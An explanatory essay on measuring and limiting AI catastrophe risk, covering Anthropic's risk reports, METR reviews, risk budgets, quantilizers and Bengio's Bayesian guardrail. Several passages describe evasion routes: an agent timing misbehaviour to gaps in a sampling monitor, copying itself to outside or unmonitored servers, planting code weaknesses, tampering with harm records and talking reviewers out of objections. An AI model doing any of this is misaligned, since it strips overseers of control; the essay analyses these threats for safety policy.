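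Anthropic's February definition of this risk includes a ratio but no absolute number. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could make a global catastrophe at least 50% more likely, but doesn't say how likely the catastrophe was to begin with. It also uses "absolute" in its own sense, to mean the risk the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's, which is useful to know but doesn't set a limit.

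The February argument goes through eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model that plants weaknesses in code for its successors to exploit, or one that copies itself to an outside server. Anthropic considers each route unlikely for some mixture of four reasons:

- Its training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous goals.
- Its tests found no such goals.
- The model wasn't capable enough to hide them.
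- Monitoring would probably catch a clumsy attempt.

For most routes the argument needs all four, and Anthropic acknowledges that a substantial change in any one could raise the risk substantially.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August is more formal. It divides misalignment into types and, for each type, multiplies the chance that it exists by the harm it would cause and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. But Anthropic fills in the formula with phrases such as "low" and "somewhat likely" instead of numbers, so the result can't be calculated. The argument's eight claims also depend on each other. The most important is that the models probably can't evade oversight without leaving evidence, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic expects many of the others to fail if it is false.

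Anthropic raised the rating to "low" because the summer's cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain, not because it had measured a higher risk. It thinks its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. Anthropic was also less confident about its strongest internal model, Model 2, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports. This fits Ord and colleagues' formula, under which a developer who becomes less sure of an argument should report a higher risk, even if the argument's conclusion stays the same.

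### What the reviewers concluded

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August argument. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggests.

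The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight, because it relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

METR came to a similar conclusion about automated research, the danger that AI makes technical progress too fast for people to manage. In February, METR agreed with Anthropic that this risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of any public report that the model had automated a whole field. In November, METR added that Anthropic's July models were still low-risk but might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, which is AI doubling the pace of AI progress.

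The reviewers could accept the conclusion while rejecting the argument for it because they knew enough about current models to doubt that these models could cause a catastrophe. This knowledge can support describing the risk as "low", but not a figure like one in a million. It also goes out of date as developers make their models more capable.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to take control from people, and that developers' own alignment tests may show only that training taught the models to pass them. Cotra finds it hard to set a confident upper limit on the risk even for the next few months.

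### Testing abilities instead of risks

Developers can't measure the risk directly, so most of them measure what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, at which a developer has to add safeguards. If a model clearly lacks an ability, nobody has to estimate how often the model would misuse it.

CoBench, one of Anthropic's tests for automated research, is a set of technical problems that the company's staff have already solved. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would identify the cause of about 85% of these problems. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 identified the cause of 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

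We can't infer how likely a catastrophe is from a score of 62.8%, or from one of 85%. Thresholds also don't account for how many copies of a model the developer runs, since the score is the same for one copy or a million. A model that can't replace a researcher may still be able to do great damage if it has the right passwords.

Tests can also become too easy. By February, Anthropic's models had done so well on its automated tests that the company based its conclusion about their research ability mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Companies can also change the thresholds, as Anthropic did with two before the August report. Mowshowitz expects a company to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but also to act on an obvious danger that no threshold covers.

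### Arguing that a system is safe

British nuclear operators have to write a safety case, a structured argument that a plant is safe enough. It starts with a main claim and breaks it down into smaller ones until there is evidence for each. Anthropic's August report has much the same structure. The format lets critics attack a particular step, as METR and Mowshowitz both did.

A safety case usually doesn't give the probability that each claim is true, and small doubts add up. If we are 99% sure that each of eight routes to catastrophe is closed, and the routes are independent, we can be only 92% sure that all of them are. To keep the total risk below one in a million, the average risk per route would have to be no more than one in 8 million. Anthropic's February report instead rates each protection as strong, moderate or weak. It lists one moderate protection and one weak one against a model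 that secretly keeps an unmonitored copy of itself running on the company's computers. Those protections might be enough to make the risk low, but nobody could infer from their ratings that it is as low as one in 8 million.

The list of routes may also be incomplete. Mowshowitz objects that a developer who lists eight dangers and prepares for them has learned little about any danger not on the list.

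### Multiplying the chances of smaller failures

Nuclear engineers also use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of a disaster from the chances of the smaller failures that would lead to it. An AI developer could try the same. With invented figures, it might look like this:

| Step | Probability | Clean tests needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts something catastrophic in a task | 1 in a million | 3 million |
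| The automatic monitor misses it | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A human reviewer misses it | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Nobody can undo it in time | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| All four | 1 in a trillion | |

Testing the whole chain of steps at once would take three trillion tasks, but testing the steps separately takes only about three million. Testing them separately is the best answer to the claim that nobody can measure very small risks.

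The method works only if each probability assumes that the earlier failures have already happened. An attempt that gets past the monitor is probably well disguised, so the human reviewer may miss 90 in 100 such attempts instead of 1 in 100. That difference alone would make the risk 90 times as high.

Unlike a valve, an AI agent might choose when to fail. One of Anthropic's monitors reads a quarter of the potentially consequential actions on the company's most common coding tools. If the monitor recognised every bad action it read, an agent that misbehaved ten times at random would have about a 6% chance of going undetected. But an agent that knew which actions the monitor would read could avoid detection every time. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of the gaps in its monitoring. A second stage, which removes false alarms, also discarded most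 of the genuine alarms in two of Anthropic's tests.

Nuclear engineers can at least compare their estimates with experience. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have melted down. That is roughly one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the American benchmark of one per 10,000, though the total includes old Soviet designs that American regulators would not have approved. Three of the five were at Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled reactors whose risks might have seemed separate. Engineers used these accidents to revise their models, but AI developers may not be able to do the same after a catastrophe.

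### Are these probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that they are, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They consider three ways of estimating the chance that AI causes human extinction:

- Insurers count past cases, but there are no past cases that closely resemble extinction by AI.
- Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI.
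- Forecasters can use their judgement, but they disagree widely. In one tournament, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records.

Ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, hardly test whether someone is good at judging tiny probabilities, so a good record on them doesn't settle the disagreement. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 forecasts to show that someone is saying "one in 10,000" about events that are really far rarer.

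Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not use such numbers as a basis for restricting what people do, because a restriction needs a justification that reasonable people can't simply reject. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a figure like 5% is a weak basis for a law. But by the same argument, if nobody can show that the risk is 5%, nobody can show that it is below one in a million either. The outcome then depends on who has to provide the proof. No very capable agent will pass if developers must show that it meets the limit, and none will fail if regulators must show that it exceeds the limit. Aviation regulators require the manufacturer to provide the proof, but manufacturers have decades of data on engines and wings. Narayanan and Kapoor could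 fairly say that the same rule for AI would in effect be a ban, though people who think extinction is at stake may consider that a reason to keep the rule.

An unreliable estimate can still show that an agent breaks an absolute limit. If a developer believes that its agent has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the agent breaks a limit of one in a million per year even if that estimate is 1,000 times too high. Showing that an agent meets the limit is much harder, because an estimate of one in a billion could be 1,000 times too low, or more if the analysis has a flaw.

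### Do relative standards avoid the problem?

Relative limits avoid part of this difficulty. The proof that a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 is at most 100 times as dangerous as a human doesn't use *p*, the human's risk per decision, so nobody has to estimate it. A developer can also use the multiple to compare designs, since a guarantee of at most 10 times the human risk is better than one of at most 100 times, whatever the human risk is.

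But whether 100 times the human risk is acceptable depends on *p*. For the fleet that makes 10^11 decisions a year, the guarantee allows a yearly risk of 10^13 × *p*, assuming a leverage of one, which nobody has measured either. To keep the yearly risk below one in a million, *p* has to be below 10^-19. By the rule of three, confirming this takes 3 × 10^19 human decisions without a catastrophe. The billion workers in the earlier example would need three million years to make that many decisions, as long as it would take to test the fleet itself.

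History provides a much weaker limit. People have had nuclear weapons for 81 years without causing their own extinction. If we treat those years as independent trials with a workforce of constant size, the rule of three puts the workforce's risk below about 4% a year. Even that overstates the strength of the evidence, because nobody would be around to record an extinction. With a multiple of 100, the fleet's guaranteed limit is also about 4% a year, or 40,000 times the limit of one in a million.

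## How could an absolute limit become a rule for one agent?

A yearly limit on the risk from all AI agents doesn't determine how many copies of an agent one developer may run, or how safe each copy has to be. A regulator could settle this by dividing the limit into risk budgets, one for each developer or fleet. The relative standard then becomes useful again, because a fleet's budget determines what multiple of the human risk it is allowed.

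Suppose a regulator allows all AI agents together a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Five developers run two fleets each, and the regulator limits each fleet to a one in a million chance per year. If all ten fleets stay within their limits, the total can't exceed one in 100,000, even if their failures are related. Aviation regulators did much the same when they divided a limit of one accident in 10 million flight-hours among about 100 kinds of failure.

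This works only if every possible catastrophe counts against somebody's budget. One company's agent might publish a weakness in power grid software, and another company's agent might then use it to cause a long blackout. Each developer could argue that its agent was harmless by itself, so the regulator would have to count such disasters against both developers' budgets.

### What one in a million allows

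A fleet's yearly risk is at most *k* × *p* × *L* × *N*, as we saw earlier. If its budget is B, it has to satisfy:

k × p × L × N ≤ B

A developer who has already decided how many copies to run can solve this for the multiple, and one who knows the multiple can solve it for the volume:

k ≤ B / (p × L × N)

N ≤ B / (k × p × L)

In the earlier example, 10,000 copies made 10^11 decisions a year, and a human had a one in 10^15 chance of causing a catastrophe with each decision. With these invented figures and a budget of one in a million, the limits are:

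| | Leverage of 1 | Leverage of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple allowed for the whole fleet | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Decisions per year allowed at *k* = 1 | 1 billion (100 copies) | 100 million (10 copies) |
| Decisions per year allowed at *k* = 100 | 10 million (1 copy) | 1 million (1 copy for five weeks) |

Even with a leverage of one, the full fleet has to be 100 times as safe per decision as a person. An agent that imitated people perfectly would have a multiple of one, so it would exceed the budget by a factor of 100.

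At high volume, then, the agent must be safer than the human. Neither imitation nor quantilizing can guarantee this, because each limits the agent's risk only to some multiple of the human's, and that multiple is never below one.

The budget in this example is also loose. If the ten fleets had to share Russell's limit of one in 100 million, each would get one in a billion, and the full fleet would have to be 100,000 times as safe per decision as a person.

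### Who gets how much?

Equal budgets for every fleet are simple but easy to exploit, because a developer could split one fleet in two and claim a second budget. Giving each company the same budget avoids this, but a company with a thousand customers would then get as much as one with 100 million. Budgets in proportion to past use would reward the companies that expanded fastest before the rule began and leave little for newcomers.

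The regulator also has to decide who needs a budget. Koessler and colleagues recommend the amount of computation used to train a model as a first filter. It is a very imperfect guide to risk, but developers can measure it easily and forecast it early. The EU's AI Act already puts models trained with more than 10^25 operations in a stricter category.

Companies could be allowed to trade their budgets. The same budget covers a billion decisions by an agent with a multiple of one, but only 10 million by an agent with a multiple of 100. If the decisions are about equally valuable, the company with the safer agent can afford to pay more for the budget, so trade should move work towards safer agents.

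But companies would bid according to their own estimates of risk. A company that underestimated its risk by a factor of 100 could outbid a careful rival and run 100 times as many copies as it should. Unless someone independent checked the estimates first, a market would favour optimistic companies as well as safe ones.

Countries would have to agree on shares too. A government whose companies are behind has little reason to accept a small share based on current use. And one country that ignores the limit can use up the whole world's budget.

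### Bringing a fleet within its budget

A developer whose 10,000 copies imitate people perfectly has to reduce their yearly risk by a factor of 100. It could run fewer copies, run them more slowly, restrict their access or have them imitate safer people. The effects of these measures multiply, so 1,000 copies with a leverage of 0.1 would meet the limit.

Volume is the easiest to check. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers can count the decisions and stop the fleet when it reaches the limit. It can't do this for copies that customers have downloaded. The regulator also has to define "decision" carefully. If an agent sends one command to 40 chemical plants instead of a separate command to each, *N* falls by a factor of 40, but the danger stays the same because *L* rises.

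Restricting an agent's access reduces the harm it can do. For all 10,000 copies to stay within the limit, their actions would have to be only a hundredth as dangerous as the same actions taken by people. If software blocks the actions responsible for 90% of the human risk, and the rest are as dangerous as before, the fleet's risk is still ten times the limit. The developer would have to find and block the actions responsible for 99% of the risk. Broad restrictions, such as keeping an agent off the internet, can also protect against dangers that nobody has listed, but they rule out a lot of useful work.

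Milder selection, which means a larger *q*, can lower a quantilizer's multiple from 100 to one but no further. It gives up less than one might expect. In the chemical plant example, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 saves about twice as much per decision as a human, but a fixed budget allows it only a tenth as many decisions as an imitator, so it saves about a fifth as much in total.

The same is true whenever no decision has a negative value. The best tenth of what people do can't be worth more than everything they do, so at a fixed budget the imitator's total is at least as high as the quantilizer's. Quantilizing is still worthwhile if running each copy is expensive or if work is scarce, for example because there is only one plant to run. It may also be the only option for a problem that ordinary human effort is very unlikely to solve.

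The developer could lower *p* with a safer base distribution, by recording only careful experts or only people who need a colleague's approval for dangerous steps. To run the whole fleet at a multiple of one, it would need people with a one in 10^17 chance of causing a catastrophe per decision, and an extremely accurate model of them. If the model mistakenly gave a catastrophic action a probability of one in 10^16, that error alone would be ten times the budget.

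### Rejecting actions that might cause harm

Another approach is to estimate the chance of harm from each action the agent proposes, and block the action if the estimate is above some threshold C. Unlike imitation, this can make the agent safer than people, because it can block actions that people would take. The limit also doesn't depend on the human risk. If every action that gets through has at most a chance C of causing a catastrophe, the fleet's yearly risk is at most *N* × C. For *N* = 10^11 decisions a year and a risk budget of one in a million, C can be at most 10^-17.

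The estimates may be wrong, though. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) address this in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* with a guardrail that uses many theories of how the world works. Each theory's weight is the probability that it is true given the evidence so far. The guardrail ranks the theories from highest weight to lowest and counts a theory as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest chance of harm that any plausible theory predicts.

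Suppose there are four theories about some proposed action, and α is 0.05:

| Theory | Weight | Predicted chance of harm | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 in a million | yes |
| B | 30% | 1 in 10,000 | yes |
| C | 9% | 1 in 1,000 | yes |
| D | 1% | 1 in 100 | no |

The guardrail's estimate is one in 1,000, while the weighted average of all four predictions is about one in 4,500. The estimate is too low only if theory D is true. A smaller α would also include D and make the guardrail more cautious.

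The researchers proved that the true theory is likely to stay in the plausible set. Let δ be the chance of failure that the developer will accept. If

α < δ × (initial weight of the true theory)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm is never higher than the guardrail's estimate, for any action at any time. The proof allows the agent's own actions to affect the data it sees. If the data were instead independent samples from an unchanging source, the guardrail would eventually need to check only one theory, the one with the highest product of weight and predicted harm. But the proof doesn't specify how much data that takes, and few agents learn from data like this.

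To fit a risk budget, the developer has to allow for the guarantee failing as well as for the actions that get through:

δ + N × C ≤ B

If each part gets half of a one-in-a-million budget, δ is one in 2 million and C is 5 × 10^-18. Since δ covers the agent's whole lifetime, the developer doesn't have to multiply it by the number of decisions. But if the true theory started with a weight of one in a million, α has to be below 5 × 10^-13, and any theory with more than about that share of the total weight could block an action.

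Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. The agent scored points for high payouts, but a payout that was too high made the machine explode and ended the game, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety. Each game lasted up to 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and few points. With α close to one, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that used the weighted average.

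When the threshold was 10%, explosions were common even with a guardrail that used the true probabilities. The problem is again volume, since 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk together have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. A threshold for single actions therefore has to be combined with a limit on the number of actions.

A running total would work better than a single risk threshold for every action. The software could subtract each action's estimated risk from the fleet's yearly budget and stop the fleet when the budget ran out. The agent could then take a few valuable but riskier actions, as long as most of its work was nearly harmless. All copies of the agent would have to share one budget, and whoever managed it would need to prevent a burst of risky work early in the year from using it up.

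The guarantee also has conditions that nobody knows how to meet in practice:

- The true theory has to be among those the guardrail considers. A complete theory of the world would be too large to compute with, so the researchers suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations.
- The data have to contain information about harm. The developer doesn't need to write down a definition, but for catastrophes there are hardly any examples to learn from.
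- The software has to calculate the weights and find the most cautious plausible theory. Neural networks could approximate both, but approximations have errors, and an agent might learn to propose actions that exploit them.

An agent might also tamper with the records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish a theory that predicts actual harm from one that predicts only recorded harm. A small enough α keeps both theories in the plausible set, so the guardrail could block a first attempt at tampering if tampering counts as harmful under the theory that predicts actual harm.

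Excessive caution may be the hardest problem. However much data there is, some simple theory that fits all of it may predict that a harmless action is dangerous. The researchers suggest that a mentor could show the agent safe behaviour, which would reintroduce a human baseline. The later method by Prinster and colleagues doesn't need a true theory, but for catastrophes it would need far more records than anyone has.

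### Limiting ability instead of risk

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, proposed on 30 November 2026 to limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. This is a relative standard with a human baseline, but it limits what AI can do rather than how much risk it poses.

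Downes (2026), in the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, considers the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair because the proposal, as it stands, doesn't specify how far above human ability the first limit would be or what safeguards would be sufficient. The proposal could still become a real limit if developers agreed on a measure and a level.

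A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested perplexity as a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is roughly as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it had to choose among ten equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could better understand and monitor their models. Perplexity doesn't measure ability relative to people, so in practice this would be a fixed limit on how well a model predicts text.

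Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He publishes Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomes shared measures, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which they practise tasks for rewards. Developers can change the figure by adjusting how they train or test a model. A limit on loss would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

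Kaplan illustrates the first drawback with several OpenAI models, using an index of overall capability:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four models but scores lower than o1 and o3. A limit of 0.9 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Kaplan would therefore combine several measures, including how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

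Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe how a developer could cheat with a model that never used the letter Z. The model could still be very capable, but it would give ordinary text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would pass any minimum set for perplexity. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. Thieves could steal those methods, or a company that broke the agreement could use them all at once.

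They still support the proposal, because even a temporary slowdown gives people more time and developers could add other limits later. One advantage of slowing progress this way is that people can measure loss now, but not the probability of a catastrophe.

Like the capability thresholds in developers' policies, a limit on an agent's ability doesn't account for how many copies a developer runs or what those copies can access. This is a gap if the limit is meant to replace a risk budget. The limit keeps the total risk low only if somebody works out how much risk each level of ability adds.

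Campos and colleagues describe how a developer can derive such a rule from the risk society will accept. The developer sets thresholds in pairs, so that if a model reaches a certain score on a test of dangerous ability, its safeguards have to reach a certain score too. Fixing any two of the accepted risk, the ability threshold and the safeguard threshold determines the third. To choose the test, the developer could, for instance, ask experts which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points.

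Suppose an agent becomes good enough at persuasion to talk human reviewers out of their objections, and this raises its leverage from one to ten. If the fleet had already used its whole budget, the developer needs safeguards that bring the leverage back down to one, or a fleet a tenth as large. If the developer has neither, Campos and colleagues would have it stop development until its safeguards are good enough. They add that few safeguards exist for the most serious risks, so in practice developers mostly have to limit what their models can do.

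### What if the human risk is wrong?

Every volume limit based on imitation depends on *p*, which nobody has measured. With a budget of one in a million and a leverage of one, the number of copies allowed at a multiple of one varies enormously:

| Human risk per decision | Copies allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10^12 | a tenth of one |
| 1 in 10^15 | 100 |
| 1 in 10^18 | 100,000 |

The 81 years since the invention of nuclear weapons show only that the whole workforce's risk of causing human extinction is below about 4% a year, or 4 in 10^15 per decision. A regulator who used that upper limit would allow about 25 copies. Developers would argue that the true risk is much lower, and nobody could prove them wrong.

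The formula still has some value without *p*. Halving the number of copies reduces the limit on risk by as much as halving the leverage does, so a developer can compare the two by cost alone. Koessler and colleagues say one advantage of risk limits is consistent decisions about where to spend on safety. A regulator could also require *k* × *L* × *N* to stay below a billion. This would limit the fleet's risk to that of 100,000 human workers, each making 10,000 decisions a year, and a developer that doubled its fleet would have to halve its multiple or its leverage. Nobody would know whether the total risk was one in a million, but the developer couldn't increase it just by buying more computers.

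### How much useful work would be left?

Cutting the fleet from 10,000 copies to 100 gives up 99% of its work, which in the example is almost as much as 10 million people do in a year. If the agents were developing medicines or preventing accidents, people would die because of the limit.

The developer could keep most of the fleet's work if it knew which decisions were dangerous. Suppose all the risk comes from 1% of the decisions, such as those that involve dangerous viruses or the controls of a power grid, and the fleet makes a billion of these risky decisions a year. If the fleet imitates people perfectly, it must give up 990 million of them but can keep the other 99% of its work.

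The developer would then need a very reliable way to recognise dangerous decisions. If its software classed one in 100 of them as harmless, 10 million would get through, enough to use up the whole budget. Someone may also still have to make the decisions the fleet gives up. If people make them, the risk no longer counts against the fleet's budget, but it stays just as high unless those people are more careful than the ones the agent imitates.
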